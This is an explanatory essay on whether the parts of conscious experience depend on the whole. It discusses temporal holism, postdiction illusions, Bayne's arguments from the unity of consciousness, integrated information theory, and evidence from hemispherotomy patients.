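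The match covers only *local* features, meaning those the whole could have at that time regardless of what it was like at other times. Suppose you hear a trumpet tune that includes one brief D. While the D sounds, both the whole experience and its part present a D. The whole also presents the entire tune, but only over the full interval, so the part doesn't have to. A holist can accept this definition because it leaves open whether the part presents a D in virtue of the whole or the other way round.

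Chuard's atomism is also compatible with the weaker holist claim that brief experiences occur only within longer ones, because the brief experiences could still completely determine the longer ones.

### The two hands of a clock

Ian Phillips gives an argument for a stronger holism, which Chuard discusses in detail. In a hundredth of a second, the second hand of a clock turns 0.06 degrees. The hour hand takes about seven seconds to turn that far and seems not to move, presumably because the change is too small to see. Yet the second hand seems to move continuously, even during that hundredth of a second.

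Phillips concludes that whether we experience motion during a very short interval can depend on what we experience over a longer one. A clock's second hand seems to move at each moment because that moment belongs to a longer experience, lasting perhaps 300 milliseconds, which presents a change big enough to see.

Chuard replies that the earlier parts of the experience are enough. By any moment, the person has already seen the second hand in visibly different places, and this could affect how it looks now. He objects to crediting the whole with a part's influence, and illustrates this with a novice samurai who learns a sword stroke from a master in the same faction. The novice owes the stroke to the master, not to the faction, and could have learned it if they had met elsewhere.

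Holists about character could accept this and still claim that something can look as if it is moving only if the person has just seen it somewhere else. The waterfall illusion suggests that this claim is false. After someone watches a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards without seeming to change position.

### A whole that hasn't finished

Chuard also asks when a whole experience could affect its parts. Suppose someone hears five notes, one per second. When the third note sounds, the experience of all five is not yet complete. If a whole must be complete before it can determine anything, it can't determine what the third note is like when the person hears it.

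The third note also belongs to more than one whole. The experience of the first three notes is complete by the end of the third, and the experience of the first four is complete a second later. Both include the third note, so the holist has to explain why only the five-note experience can determine what hearing that note is like. If the three-note experience is enough, then one part of the five-note experience determines what another part is like, as atomists allow.

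A holist will probably say that a whole can determine its parts before it has finished. Chuard accepts that something can depend on what happens later. Consequentialists, for example, think that whether an action was right can depend on how much happiness it later produces. But he thinks experience is different because of how the brain works. If a precisely aimed electrical pulse interrupts the relevant brain activity just before the third note would reach consciousness, the person won't hear that note. If the pulse comes just after they hear the third note, it may stop them from hearing the fourth, but it seems too late to affect their experience of the third. A holist who disagrees must reject either the usual view that earlier brain activity causes later brain activity, or the usual view of how experience depends on the brain.

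In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello give a similar case about whether someone is conscious at all. Two exact duplicates stare at red walls in identical rooms, and just after noon a bomb destroys one room. It seems obvious that both people are conscious at noon. But if consciousness at noon depended entirely on what happened next, and chance decided whether the bomb went off, then at noon there could be a fifty-fifty chance that someone was conscious at that moment.

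They then argue that our most basic experiences have no minimum duration. Suppose that each lasts at least a tenth of a second, and that being conscious now never depends entirely on the future. Anyone conscious at noon must then have been conscious for the preceding tenth of a second. The same reasoning applies to the start of that tenth, and after 36,000 steps it reaches eleven o'clock. Repeating it without end implies that the person has always been conscious, even before the Big Bang.

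Builes and Impagnatiello conclude that basic experiences are instantaneous. The strongest objection, they admit, is that the brain processes behind experience seem to take time, but they suggest that current neuroscience may describe those processes too coarsely. Their argument is a problem for holists who think that basic experiences have a minimum duration, since these holists must accept that the first moment of a person's consciousness depends on what comes next. But holists can make this less strange by denying that consciousness has a sharp beginning, and Builes and Impagnatiello agree that people who reject their conclusion should probably treat consciousness as vague.

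### Later flashes and taps

Some experiments seem to show that later events affect earlier experiences, which psychologists call *postdiction*. In the 1970s, Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau studied *colour phi*, in which two spots of different colours flash one after the other, close together. If a red spot lasts for 150 milliseconds and a green one follows after a gap of 50 milliseconds, people tend to see a single spot that moves across and abruptly turns green about halfway. They seem to see the change before the green spot appears, even though they could not have known from the red spot which colour was coming.

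The *cutaneous rabbit* is a similar illusion of touch. An experimenter taps someone's forearm five times at three places, with 40 to 80 milliseconds between taps. The person feels taps hopping along the arm, some at places the experimenter never touched. Where an early tap seems to land depends on where the later ones land. Grabot, Kayser and van Wassenhove describe a version with three flashes, evenly spaced in time but not in position. The last flash changes how people see the earlier ones, so that all three appear evenly spaced. *What you saw is what you will hear* reports an effect across two senses, in which a flash accompanied by a beep changes where people saw an earlier, illusory flash.

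These results show that a later *stimulus* can affect how people experience an earlier one, but they don't show that a later *experience* can affect an earlier one. Shinsuke Shimojo, one of the researchers behind the illusion with beeps, explains in Live Science's *How This Time-Traveling Illusion Tricks Your Brain* that people become conscious of a stimulus only after their brains have processed it, and other stimuli can arrive in the meantime.

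To see how this works in colour phi, suppose that every experience comes 200 milliseconds after the event it seems to present:

| Event | Time of the event | Time of the experience |
|---|---|---|
| The red spot appears | 0 ms | 200 ms |
| The spot seems to turn green halfway | 175 ms (illusory) | 375 ms |
| The green spot appears | 200 ms | 400 ms |

By the time the person sees the spot change colour, light from the green spot has been reaching their eyes for 175 milliseconds. Signals from that light can help produce the experience of the change, even though the person doesn't see the green spot in its final place until slightly later. Causes still come before their effects, and no experience depends on a later one.

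The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* describes a "delayed response" model of this kind. People might instead first see a motionless red spot and then misremember it as moving and turning green. Here too, the original experience wouldn't depend on later experience, because only the memory would change.

Researchers disagree about how long the delay is. Fleming and Michel propose 350 to 450 milliseconds, a figure that *On the speed of conscious perception* calls premature. In *Too slow to see?*, Arstila and Railo argue that conscious perception can emerge after about 200 milliseconds, and that Fleming and Michel rely on rare kinds of postdiction. In *Postdiction and the Speed of Consciousness*, Phillips denies that postdiction shows that consciousness is slow at all. The explanation of colour phi and the rabbit doesn't need the longer delay, because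 the stimuli follow each other so quickly.

### Walking or running?

Delayed processing removes one reason for holism but doesn't refute it. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, holds that our experiences occur in the same order as the events they seem to present. On this view, people shown colour phi would experience red, then the change, then green, which fits the table. He could therefore accept the delay and still claim that a moment of experience depends on the longer experience it belongs to.

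The holist's best reply to Chuard is that this dependence doesn't involve later events affecting earlier ones. Phillips compares experience to walking and running. A walker alternates between having one foot and two feet on the ground, while a runner alternates between one and none. When someone has one foot on the ground, whether they are walking or running may depend on their next step, but that step doesn't cause anything to happen earlier. Chuard answers that runners already lean forward and tense different muscles before the next step, and that someone who has just set off may be neither walking nor running until they take it. The second suggestion is hard to accept, because we normally count the first stride of a run as part of the run.

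The holist can answer the argument about the electrical pulse in a similar way. If the brain process behind an experience takes 300 milliseconds, a pulse that stops it halfway might prevent the whole experience rather than leave its first half intact. Chuard says that Phillips applies the usual causal picture only to longer stretches of experience, not to the moments within them. Chuard objects that the brain activity at a given moment would then match the experience without being responsible for it. But the holist can reply that whatever causes the whole process also causes its middle, just as whatever makes someone sneeze also causes the middle of the sneeze.

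This reply works only for very short intervals, since Phillips has in mind experiences of half a second or less. It doesn't show that the B depends on a C that comes a second later, or that the first step of a proof depends on the last. Even within half a second, the dependence would be very hard to test. Experimenters would have to end someone's experience a few hundredths of a second after a note began, and then find out what the note had been like. Anyone who recovered and told them would be relying on memory, which might have changed.

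## Are the parts of an intact conscious field conscious independently?

According to Bayne's holism about conscious status, hearing a bell is conscious only as part of a conscious field. Similarly, a cross on a slip of paper is a vote only as part of an election, although it would have the same shape anywhere.

Bayne, however, comes close to atomism about character. In *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures* (2007), he says that his toothache could exist in a vast number of different experiences, and that cases in which one part depends on another, as in a Gestalt, are rare.

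### Building blocks and unified fields

Bayne builds on the work of the philosopher John Searle, who described two models of consciousness in 2000. On the *building-block* model, a conscious field consists of smaller conscious items, such as an experience of red and the taste of coffee. If scientists could explain what makes one item conscious, they could use that to explain the rest. On the *unified-field* model, a person must already be conscious to see red, and seeing red changes the form of the existing field. Searle imagined a person who wakes from dreamless sleep in a dark room and feels little except the bed and the covers. The conscious field begins when the person wakes, and turning on the light changes its form.

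Searle regarded the models as rival scientific hypotheses and suggested where their predictions differ. Suppose doctors could trigger the brain activity for red in a patient who was completely unconscious but whose brain was otherwise working normally. The building-block model predicts the patient would experience red and nothing else. Searle doubted this could happen. Even if it did, the patient could hardly tell anyone at the time and might remember nothing afterwards.

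Bayne made the contrast more precise by asking about the smallest amount of brain activity that goes with each experience. On the building-block model, the activity for hearing the bell and the activity for seeing the tree have no part in common. On the unified-field model, they share a component that generates the field. Hearing the bell might need that component plus some auditory activity, and seeing the tree might need the same component plus some visual activity.

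Put this way, the holism is weaker than it first sounds. If F and the auditory activity are enough for hearing the bell, the person could hear the bell without seeing anything. The hearing needs the mechanism that generates a field, but it doesn't obviously need any other experience. Bayne does think that some experiences depend on others, and suggests in *The Quilt of Consciousness* that a pain in the leg may require an overall sense of the body. But that claim is about particular kinds of experience and doesn't follow from the existence of F.

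### What scientific theories imply

The neuroscientists Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels hold the most extreme building-block view. Different parts of the visual brain specialise in colour, motion and shape, and Zeki and Bartels think activity in each part produces its own "micro-consciousness". On their view, the brain then joins experiences that are already conscious.

Zeki's main evidence is that people don't become aware of all these features at once. In experiments Zeki (2015) reviews in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, a patch on one half of a screen switches rapidly between red and green while a pattern on the other half switches between moving up and down. People have to say which colour went with which direction. Their mistakes suggest that they see a change of colour about 80 milliseconds before a simultaneous change of direction, and about 40 milliseconds before a simultaneous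 change in the orientation of lines. Zeki concludes that no central clock delays the faster systems to match the slower ones.

The lag depends on the task. Some researchers find no lag when people judge only which change came first, and its size varies with the angle through which the motion turns. But even a fixed lag would not show that colour is conscious independently, because colour could enter a single field before motion does.

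O'Brien and Opie (1998), in *The disunity of consciousness*, defend larger units. They think each person has several consciousnesses running in parallel, at least one for each sense, like the separate tracks of a studio recording. On their view, apparent unity is only agreement between the tracks, as when we feel a hand where we see it. Their evidence includes a woman who could no longer see motion after damage to part of her visual brain. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, but she could still hear and feel movement, and her sight seemed otherwise normal.

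Such cases show less than O'Brien and Opie need. The woman's other experiences were conscious without any experience of visual motion, just as we still hear when we close our eyes. It doesn't follow that an experience of visual motion could have been conscious without the others.

The theories that researchers discuss most today are harder to classify as atomistic or holistic. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's *recurrent processing* theory, we see something consciously when signals pass from lower to higher visual areas and back again. Bayne classes the theory as atomistic because it doesn't require loops in different senses to join into one, though it doesn't rule this out either.

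According to global workspace theory, many unconscious processes compete to have their information broadcast across the brain. *Theories of Consciousness* explains that the broadcast makes the information available to all the brain's cognitive mechanisms, and that on this theory being phenomenally conscious just is being broadcast. Bayne considers the theory holistic because its defenders usually say that only one representation can win the competition at a time. But the theory implies that if the winner represented only a bell, hearing the bell would be conscious alone, though it would still depend on the workspace.

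### Integrated information theory and its exclusion rule

*Integrated information theory* (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, comes closest to a strict holism about conscious status. Bayne favoured an early relative of it, the "dynamic core" model, on which consciousness depends on a shifting set of loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version of IIT in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023). They start from features they believe every experience has, such as being unified and being definite, which means containing what it contains and nothing more. They then ask what a physical system must be like to account for those features.

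For any set of interacting units, such as neurons, the theory defines a quantity φ (phi). Roughly, φ measures how much dividing the set would change the units' effects on one another, using the division that changes them least. If the set falls into two groups that don't interact with each other, φ is zero.

Many overlapping sets in one brain will have some φ, and the exclusion rule says that only the set with the most can be conscious. Suppose that four neurons have these values:

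| Set | φ | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | No |
| A, B and C | 5 | Yes |
| A, B, C and D | 4 | No |

The pair A and B is not conscious, although it might have been if C had not been connected to it. The larger set of four is not conscious either. A separate set that shared no neurons with A, B and C could have its own experience.

Each smaller set inside the winning set that has an irreducible effect within the system still contributes what the theory calls a *distinction*, and *relations* connect distinctions that overlap. The theory identifies an experience with the whole structure of distinctions and relations. Hearing the bell would then be a portion of that structure, and no portion has a separate experience of its own.

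Without the exclusion rule, IIT would imply that a brain supports a vast number of overlapping experiences, one for a whole set of neurons, another for that set minus one neuron, and so on. Defenders of IIT say that this would count the same causal powers repeatedly and that it conflicts with the definite borders of experience. The second reason is weak because, even if my experience has definite borders, so might a smaller experience that depended on some of the same neurons, and I would not expect to find it by examining my own. We can therefore use IIT to work out what follows if the exclusion rule is true, but people who doubt holism about conscious status can doubt the rule for the same reasons.

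### Features that come loose

Bayne's first argument is against Zeki and Bartels. For us to see a grey donkey carrying a child in a blue jacket, the visual system has to combine the grey with the donkey and the blue with the jacket, which psychologists call *feature binding*. If colour and shape were each conscious before binding, we should be able to experience them separately. But we don't seem to see colours that belong to nothing, or shapes with no colour or brightness.

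O'Brien and Opie describe people who apparently experience visual features without binding them together. Some patients recovering from damage to the primary visual cortex at first see motion, usually rotating, without form or colour. Next they see an even brightness that fills the visual field. When colours return, they look like films floating in space, and only later appear to belong to objects. These reports are a serious problem for the claim that features must be bound before they can be conscious. Bayne doesn't rely much on that claim, and adds other possible exceptions, such as anxiety that isn't about anything and isn't felt in any part of the body.

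However, the floating colours do not show that colour is conscious independently of the field. A patient who sees a film of colour detached from any object presumably also hears the doctor and feels the bed, and experiences all of this together.

Bayne's second argument is that the senses influence one another too much, as in the McGurk effect, to work independently. He admits that this doesn't refute atomism. Separate processes can interact and still be separate, and O'Brien and Opie could posit as much interaction as the experiments require.

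### The argument from missing fragments

Bayne relies most on the unity of consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's experiences normally occur together, as parts of a total experience.
2. If these experiences were conscious independently, the brain would need a further mechanism to join them.
3. Mechanisms in the brain sometimes fail while others keep working.
4. So some patients should have experiences that are conscious but don't belong to any total experience.
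5. No known disorder leaves patients with such fragments.
6. So experiences are probably not conscious independently.

The holist does not need a mechanism to join the parts of the conscious field, because whatever makes the parts conscious makes them conscious together. Bayne compares the parts to the organs of a body, which do not have to be assembled.

Bayne considers disorders that might look like counterexamples. People with *apperceptive agnosia* can see the parts of a cup without being able to see them as a cup. They have lost the ability to combine the parts into one object, but they still experience the parts together. Cutting the connections between the brain's hemispheres might leave a patient with two streams of consciousness, but Bayne compares this to splitting a coconut with an axe, rather than separating an orange into segments that were already there, since nobody thinks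 that ordinary consciousness has just two segments.

An atomist can question the second step. Perhaps experiences occur together whenever the brain areas responsible for them are connected in the right way, without a separate mechanism to join them. O'Brien and Opie suggest something like this for the agreement between the senses. Damage to the connections could still isolate an experience, but it might also stop the isolated area from working normally, so the experience would disappear rather than survive as a fragment. In *Combining Minds*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs raises the possibility that the parts of a unified field belong to smaller subjects as well as to the whole person. If so, unity alone wouldn't show that the parts lack a consciousness of their own.

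The fifth step has a bigger problem. Suppose damage isolates a patient's experience of a red patch from everything else in the brain. The fragment would have no access to speech or memory and no control over the patient's hands. If asked about the patch, the patient would sincerely say they saw nothing, and a doctor would record a loss of vision.

Some real patients fit this description. People with *extinction*, usually after damage to one side of the brain, can see an object on their left when it is alone but miss it when another appears on the right. In experiments by Geraint Rees and colleagues, visual areas that respond to particular kinds of object still responded strongly to objects that patients said they hadn't seen. Bayne assumes that these patients had no experience of the missed object, though he calls it a "live option" that they did experience it but couldn't report it, as the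 philosopher Ned Block has suggested.

### Would anyone notice a fragment?

The lack of known fragments counts against atomism only if someone would probably have noticed them if they existed, just as a silent smoke alarm is evidence that there is no fire only if its battery works.

Suppose atomism leads us to expect fragments in a hundred patients, and doctors have a 1 per cent chance of recognising each one. The chance of missing all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If holism predicts no fragments at all, finding none would favour it by less than three to one. If isolation itself prevents a fragment from affecting anything a doctor could observe, the chance of recognising one is zero and examining more patients won't help.

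Bayne discusses experiences of this kind in *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, another chapter of his book. He calls them "deeply inaccessible" and sets them aside because we have no evidence that they exist. He compares them to the scenarios of radical scepticism, which scientists can ignore when building theories. This is a fair reason not to believe in fragments, but it doesn't justify treating their apparent absence as evidence against atomism, as his main argument requires.

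A fragment might be only partly isolated and have some effect on behaviour. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, Bayne argues that deliberate action can be evidence of consciousness even when the subject can't describe an experience, since we judge that a lioness sees the gazelle she is stalking. He then discusses two studies that an atomist might find encouraging:

- Three patients who were blind in part of the visual field learned to blink or press a key when a light flashed there. When they had to say "yes" instead, they did no better than chance.
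- People without brain damage had to respond to a flash of 200 milliseconds by blinking, pressing a button and saying "yes", all at once. They sometimes pressed the button without speaking, and often didn't realise that their responses disagreed.

An isolated experience that could affect a finger but not the voice would produce results like these, but so would unconscious processing, which many scientists would consider the simpler explanation. Bayne thinks that the fewer systems a piece of information can influence, the less reason we have to attribute a conscious experience to the person. That seems right if the question is whether the *person* saw the light. But the more isolated an experience is, the less likely his method is to count it as an experience, so the method is a poor way to find out whether isolated experiences exist.

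George Sperling's 1960 experiments provide better evidence that experience can exceed what people report. Sperling showed people twelve letters and digits, in three rows of four, for roughly a quarter of a second. When they tried to report the whole display, they managed 4.3 characters on average. When a tone just after the display told them which row to report, trained observers managed about three of the four. Since they didn't know in advance which row it would be, they must have had information about roughly nine characters.

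According to Block, the observers consciously saw most of the characters in detail but could report only some of them. Block (2008) defends this interpretation against 32 commentators in *Overflow, access, and attention*. Others, including Phillips, explain the results differently. Even if Block is right, the experiences of the unreported letters aren't fragments in Bayne's sense, because the observers could have reported any row if the tone had cued it. The experiments therefore make unreportable experiences more plausible without providing an example of one.

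### Competition and waking up

Bayne also argues from the way contents seem to compete for consciousness. If one eye is shown a house and the other a sunflower, most people see the two pictures alternately. More generally, whether something becomes conscious depends on how strongly the brain responds to it compared with everything else. A faint hum may be noticeable in a library but not at a party. Bayne thinks this dependence would be odd if each kind of experience came from a mechanism that worked alone.

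An atomist can compare the mechanisms to committee members, who each have their own voice even though whether they get to speak depends on who else is speaking. Bayne replies that mechanisms this interdependent may be parts of one mechanism. This reply is too quick, because two bakeries can compete so fiercely that one closes whenever the other cuts its prices, and each is still a bakery in its own right while it is open. Competition can therefore explain which contents become conscious without showing whether each one, once conscious, depends on the others.

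A similar argument appeals to sleep and waking. When people wake, consciousness seems to return across the whole field, though perhaps gradually. They don't usually recover sight first, then hearing, then emotion. Dreaming, drunkenness and delirium also tend to affect a person's experience as a whole. Bayne mentions lucid dreamers and daydreamers as possible exceptions, since they may combine features of waking and dreaming.

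The holist expects all this, because the parts share a field. But separate parts could also go out together because they depend on a common source, as the lamps in a town do when a power station fails. Bayne acknowledges this reply but finds his own explanation simpler. He is right that it is simpler, but both models predict the same thing, so the observation can't favour either by much.

### Local activity and separate effects

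The atomist's main scientific argument is that different experiences go with activity in different parts of the brain. Area MT is closely involved in seeing motion, and other regions in seeing faces or colours. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher proposed that the neural correlate of being aware of a visual feature lies in the structure that analyses that feature. If so, the brain has many sources of consciousness and needs no central one.

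Bayne answers by distinguishing parts of what such studies measure. The *total correlate* of an experience is the smallest amount of brain activity sufficient for it. One part of this, the *differentiating correlate*, accounts for what the experience is about and so distinguishes it from the person's other experiences. The rest is the *non-differentiating correlate*, which the person's other experiences share. Activity in MT may be the differentiating correlate of seeing motion, but nobody has shown that it is the total correlate. Bayne doubts that a slice of MT kept in a bottle would have any visual experience, however much it was electrically stimulated.

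Studies like Kanwisher's compare people who are conscious of one thing with people who are conscious of another, so they can't identify what all conscious people have in common. Bayne wants researchers to also compare conscious people with people under anaesthetic or in a coma. Such comparisons implicate the thalamus and nearby structures. Bayne suggests that activity in the cortex becomes conscious when it joins a loop with the thalamus, which would also explain why strong activity in the visual areas of patients with extinction isn't always enough for consciousness.

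This answers Kanwisher, but it doesn't establish holism. An atomist can agree that MT needs the thalamus but regard it as like a power supply, necessary for the experience without being part of it. Bayne thinks it is a part. The thalamus would be active either way, so finding that it always accompanies consciousness can't settle who is right. In principle, scientists could try to replace the signals from the thalamus with artificial ones that kept MT working exactly as before. If the person still saw motion, the thalamus would look more like a power supply. But if the scientists had replaced everything the person needed to report the motion, they would again have no way to find out whether the person saw it.

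Atomists can also point out that different experiences have different effects. Toothache makes people see a dentist, and thirst makes them get a drink. Bayne replies that a ball's weight and colour also have different effects, though neither could exist without the ball. The reply is convincing, because things can have different effects without existing separately.

A subtler argument is that if someone's total experience includes a pain in the left leg, the rest of it is already an independent unit, because it could have occurred without the pain as a total experience in its own right. Bayne compares this to a football match with five minutes of stoppage time. If the referee had stopped play a minute earlier, the play up to then would have been a complete match, but because play continued, it was only most of one. Similarly, the rest of the experience could have been a total experience without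 the pain, but that doesn't make it one when the pain is present.

Bayne grants the argument's starting point, that the same specific kind of experience can often occur in different total experiences. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, likewise say that someone could see a red book without hearing birds sing. This is compatible with holism about conscious status.

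### Testing the workspace theory against IIT

In 2025, a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published a direct test of workspace theory and IIT in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted, and researchers who were committed to neither theory ran the experiments.

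The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared from one of three angles and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button only for target pictures, so the researchers could study what happened when people saw a picture without reporting it. They measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

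The theories disagree about the importance of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, compared with areas further back.

| | Workspace theory predicted | IIT predicted | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about what people saw | The prefrontal cortex should carry it | Areas at the back should carry it, with no need for the prefrontal cortex | Both carried information about the kind of picture, but only the back carried information about its angle |
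| Activity while the picture stayed on | A prefrontal burst when it appeared and another when it vanished | Activity at the back for as long as it lasted | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no second prefrontal burst |
| Coordination between areas | Brief coordination between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas | Lasting coordination among areas at the back | Some coordination between frontal and visual areas, but no lasting coordination at the back |

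The results challenged both theories. Participants presumably noticed when a picture vanished and which way a face was turned, so workspace theorists have to explain why the prefrontal cortex showed so little sign of either. IIT's predictions about where the activity would be and how long it would last did better, but the missing coordination matters more to the theory because, according to IIT, consciousness depends on how areas are connected. Its defenders can reply that the electrodes covered too little of the brain to detect the coordination.

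None of this is much evidence about whether the parts of a field are conscious independently. Every participant was awake throughout, and the experiment compared one thing they saw with another. In Bayne's terms, it was a search for differentiating correlates. Nobody tested whether seeing a face would have been conscious without the rest of the participant's experience. Lasting activity at the back of the brain fits recurrent processing theory, which Bayne classes as atomistic, just as well as it fits IIT. Even if the lasting coordination had appeared, an atomist could have said it joined experiences that were already conscious.

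A smaller study from the same spring, *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), is closer to Bayne's concerns. It used simultaneous recordings from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of five patients who had electrodes there as part of a treatment for headaches. The patients looked for a picture so faint that they saw it only some of the time. When they saw it, certain inner parts of the thalamus responded earlier and more strongly than the prefrontal cortex, and seemed to drive activity there. This fits Bayne's suggestion that contents become conscious by joining a loop with the thalamus. It also fits the power-supply view, because the thalamus could control which contents become conscious without contributing any content itself.

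## Could a component of a larger system have an experience of its own?

If the thalamus only keeps the cortex active, a piece of cortex might have experiences by itself as long as something else kept it active. It might even have them while still part of the brain, as a small subject inside a larger one. Neither holism nor atomism fully settles whether these things are possible.

Suppose nobody can see brown without seeing something brighter, and a surgeon isolates the tissue responsible for someone's experience of a brown table. If the brown depends deeply on brighter surroundings, the isolated tissue can't produce an experience of that exact brown. It could still produce an experience of orange, or of a colour nobody has seen before. Holism about character therefore limits which experience a separated part could have, but doesn't imply that the part would have none.

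Holism about conscious status implies that the experience of the table wasn't conscious independently before the operation. It leaves open whether the tissue generates a small field of its own afterwards. Atomism about character implies that exactly the same brown could occur alone, but it doesn't imply that the isolated tissue would produce that brown, or any experience at all.

### Clouds and statues

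Bayne used the football match to reply to the argument that if the rest of a person's experience could have been a total experience without a pain in the leg, it is already an independent unit while the pain lasts. In *The Quilt of Consciousness*, he also borrows two comparisons from the philosopher Michael Tye. The eastern half of a cloud would be a cloud if the wind blew the rest away, and a sculptor could carve a smaller statue out of a large one, but until that happens there is only one cloud and one statue.

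Bayne also points out that if a pain in the leg can't occur without an overall sense of the body, the argument has the awkward result that the rest of the experience is an independent unit but the pain is not. The argument also seems to produce too many units. The person might have lacked an itch or the hum of the fridge instead of the pain, and the remainder would have been different in each case. One total experience would then contain a great many independent units that overlapped almost completely.

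The comparisons show that a part which could exist alone needn't already be the same kind of thing as the whole. But they are less convincing about consciousness, because what counts as a cloud depends partly on where its edges are. When the western half blows away, the eastern half gains an edge, though its droplets may stay just as they were. It would be stranger if brain tissue that went on working exactly as before became conscious only because the tissue next to it was gone. Defenders of IIT's exclusion rule accept this kind of consequence. Bayne can avoid it in practice, because real tissue doesn't go on working as before. He expects no experience from a slice of MT in a bottle because the slice has lost the activity that the person's conscious states normally share.

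### Cortex cut off inside the skull

Surgeons sometimes create something like Bayne's slice on a much larger scale. To treat severe epilepsy, usually in children, they may perform a *hemispherotomy*, which cuts the nerve connections between diseased cortex and the rest of the brain, including the thalamus and brainstem. The isolated cortex stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply. In some patients it still receives signals from the nose, but otherwise it gets no sensory input, and it cannot control the body.

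The other hemisphere clearly supports consciousness after the operation, since patients recover at least some of their movement and thinking and can report how they feel. So a large part of a brain can be conscious on its own. It doesn't follow that this part had a separate consciousness before the operation, just as the eastern half of the cloud wasn't already a second cloud.

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), including Bayne, analysed scalp recordings of brain waves from ten children while they were awake. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large rear portion of one in the other three. Each child was recorded within a year before surgery and again between seven months and three years after it.

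The researchers measured the strength of very slow waves, below two cycles a second, and how steeply the power of the signal fell as frequency rose. Roughly:

power = *c* × frequency^*k*

Here *c* is a constant and *k*, the *spectral exponent*, is negative. Doubling the frequency divides the power by four if *k* is −2 and by eight if *k* is −3. Strongly negative values are typical of deep sleep, general anaesthesia and the vegetative state.

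After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. In the matching area on the other side, it did so in only five, with no clear change overall. Colombo and colleagues compared both sides with recordings from 44 children without neurological problems who had napped in a clinic. The connected side came closest to the values for waking children, while the isolated side fell between the values for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. But the isolated side's slow waves were smaller and longer than those of ordinary sleep, and it had no *spindles*, the short bursts of faster activity that originate in the thalamus.

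Colombo and colleagues conclude provisionally that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. The same asymmetry appeared in every child, which is strong evidence that the two sides were in different states, but the slow waves are weaker evidence of a lack of experience. In a survey they cite, people in the deepest stage of sleep had no conscious experience in only about 70 per cent of cases. The waves in the isolated cortex resemble a type that predicts reports of no experience, though the researchers want to confirm this with more electrodes. Scalp recordings can also miss small patches of wakeful activity. In another patient, whose surgeons had isolated part of a frontal lobe, electrodes inside the brain found a pattern typical of the deepest anaesthesia.

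The evidence from brain scans is more mixed. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) found organised networks in the isolated hemispheres of two children. A computer classifier matched the activity most closely to that of patients in a minimally conscious state.

In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) report scans of 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people. They looked for the *default-mode network*, a set of brain regions that become more active when people remember or daydream. The network was intact enough to analyse in only eight of the isolated hemispheres, and in these, activity in its regions still rose and fell together. But activity elsewhere in the hemisphere was less likely than usual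 to fall as the network's activity rose.

Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Its necessity is doubtful because, as Colombo and colleagues note, the network can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences. It can also persist in coma and deep sleep. Both teams suggest stimulating the isolated cortex and measuring the complexity of its response, which can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. Where the cortex still receives signals from the nose, researchers could also test whether it distinguishes familiar smells from unfamiliar ones.

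Even a definite answer would not refute the philosophical views. If an isolated hemisphere were conscious, it might have become so only after the operation, as Bayne's holism allows. If it were unconscious, the same sights and sounds could still occur alone in a brain with better support, as atomists about character believe. The most useful finding is that activity in the connected hemisphere didn't slow down, although it too had lost its links to the other side, so wakeful activity seems to depend more on signals from below the cortex than on signals from the opposite hemisphere. This fits both Bayne's view and the power-supply view, as do the recordings from the thalamus.

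### Can a part and a whole share an experience?

*Constitutive panpsychists* think that all matter has some simple form of consciousness, and that a human mind is made of vast numbers of tiny minds. This view faces the *combination problem*, which is the difficulty of explaining how tiny minds could combine into a larger one.

Suppose that part of your visual system is itself a subject. You see a red book and hear a bell, while the small subject only sees the book. If you are partly made of this subject, it is natural to say that a single experience of seeing the book belongs to both of you. Basile, in *It Must be True*, uses holism about character to argue against this kind of sharing. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, sets out the argument in steps, which for this example are roughly:

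1. The character of an experience depends partly on which other experiences it is unified with.
2. You see the book and hear the bell together, so for you the character of the seeing depends partly on the bell.
3. The small subject doesn't hear the bell, so for it the character of the seeing doesn't depend on the bell.
4. So the same experience has one character for you and another for the small subject.
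5. An experience has its character essentially, so it can't have two.

The argument doesn't require complete holism. Even if only the experience of brown depended on a brighter neighbour, a small subject still couldn't share your experience of brown without also sharing your experience of the neighbour.

Roelofs rejects step 3. According to step 1, what the seeing is like depends on which experiences it is unified with, not on which experiences its subject has. The seeing is unified with the hearing whichever subject we consider, so the bell can affect what the seeing is like for the small subject too. Similarly, if two people own a house together and only one of them owns the tree that shades it, the house is equally dark for both.

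The philosopher Sam Coleman imagines one subject who experiences only red and another who experiences only blue. A mind made up of both, he argues, would have to experience red to the exclusion of blue and blue to the exclusion of red, which is incoherent. In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs replies that "to the exclusion of blue" may just mean that the first subject doesn't experience blue. The whole needn't inherit that absence, since a house can contain asbestos even if its kitchen doesn't. If the phrase instead describes how red feels to the first subject, joining the two subjects could change how it feels to that subject as well as to the whole.

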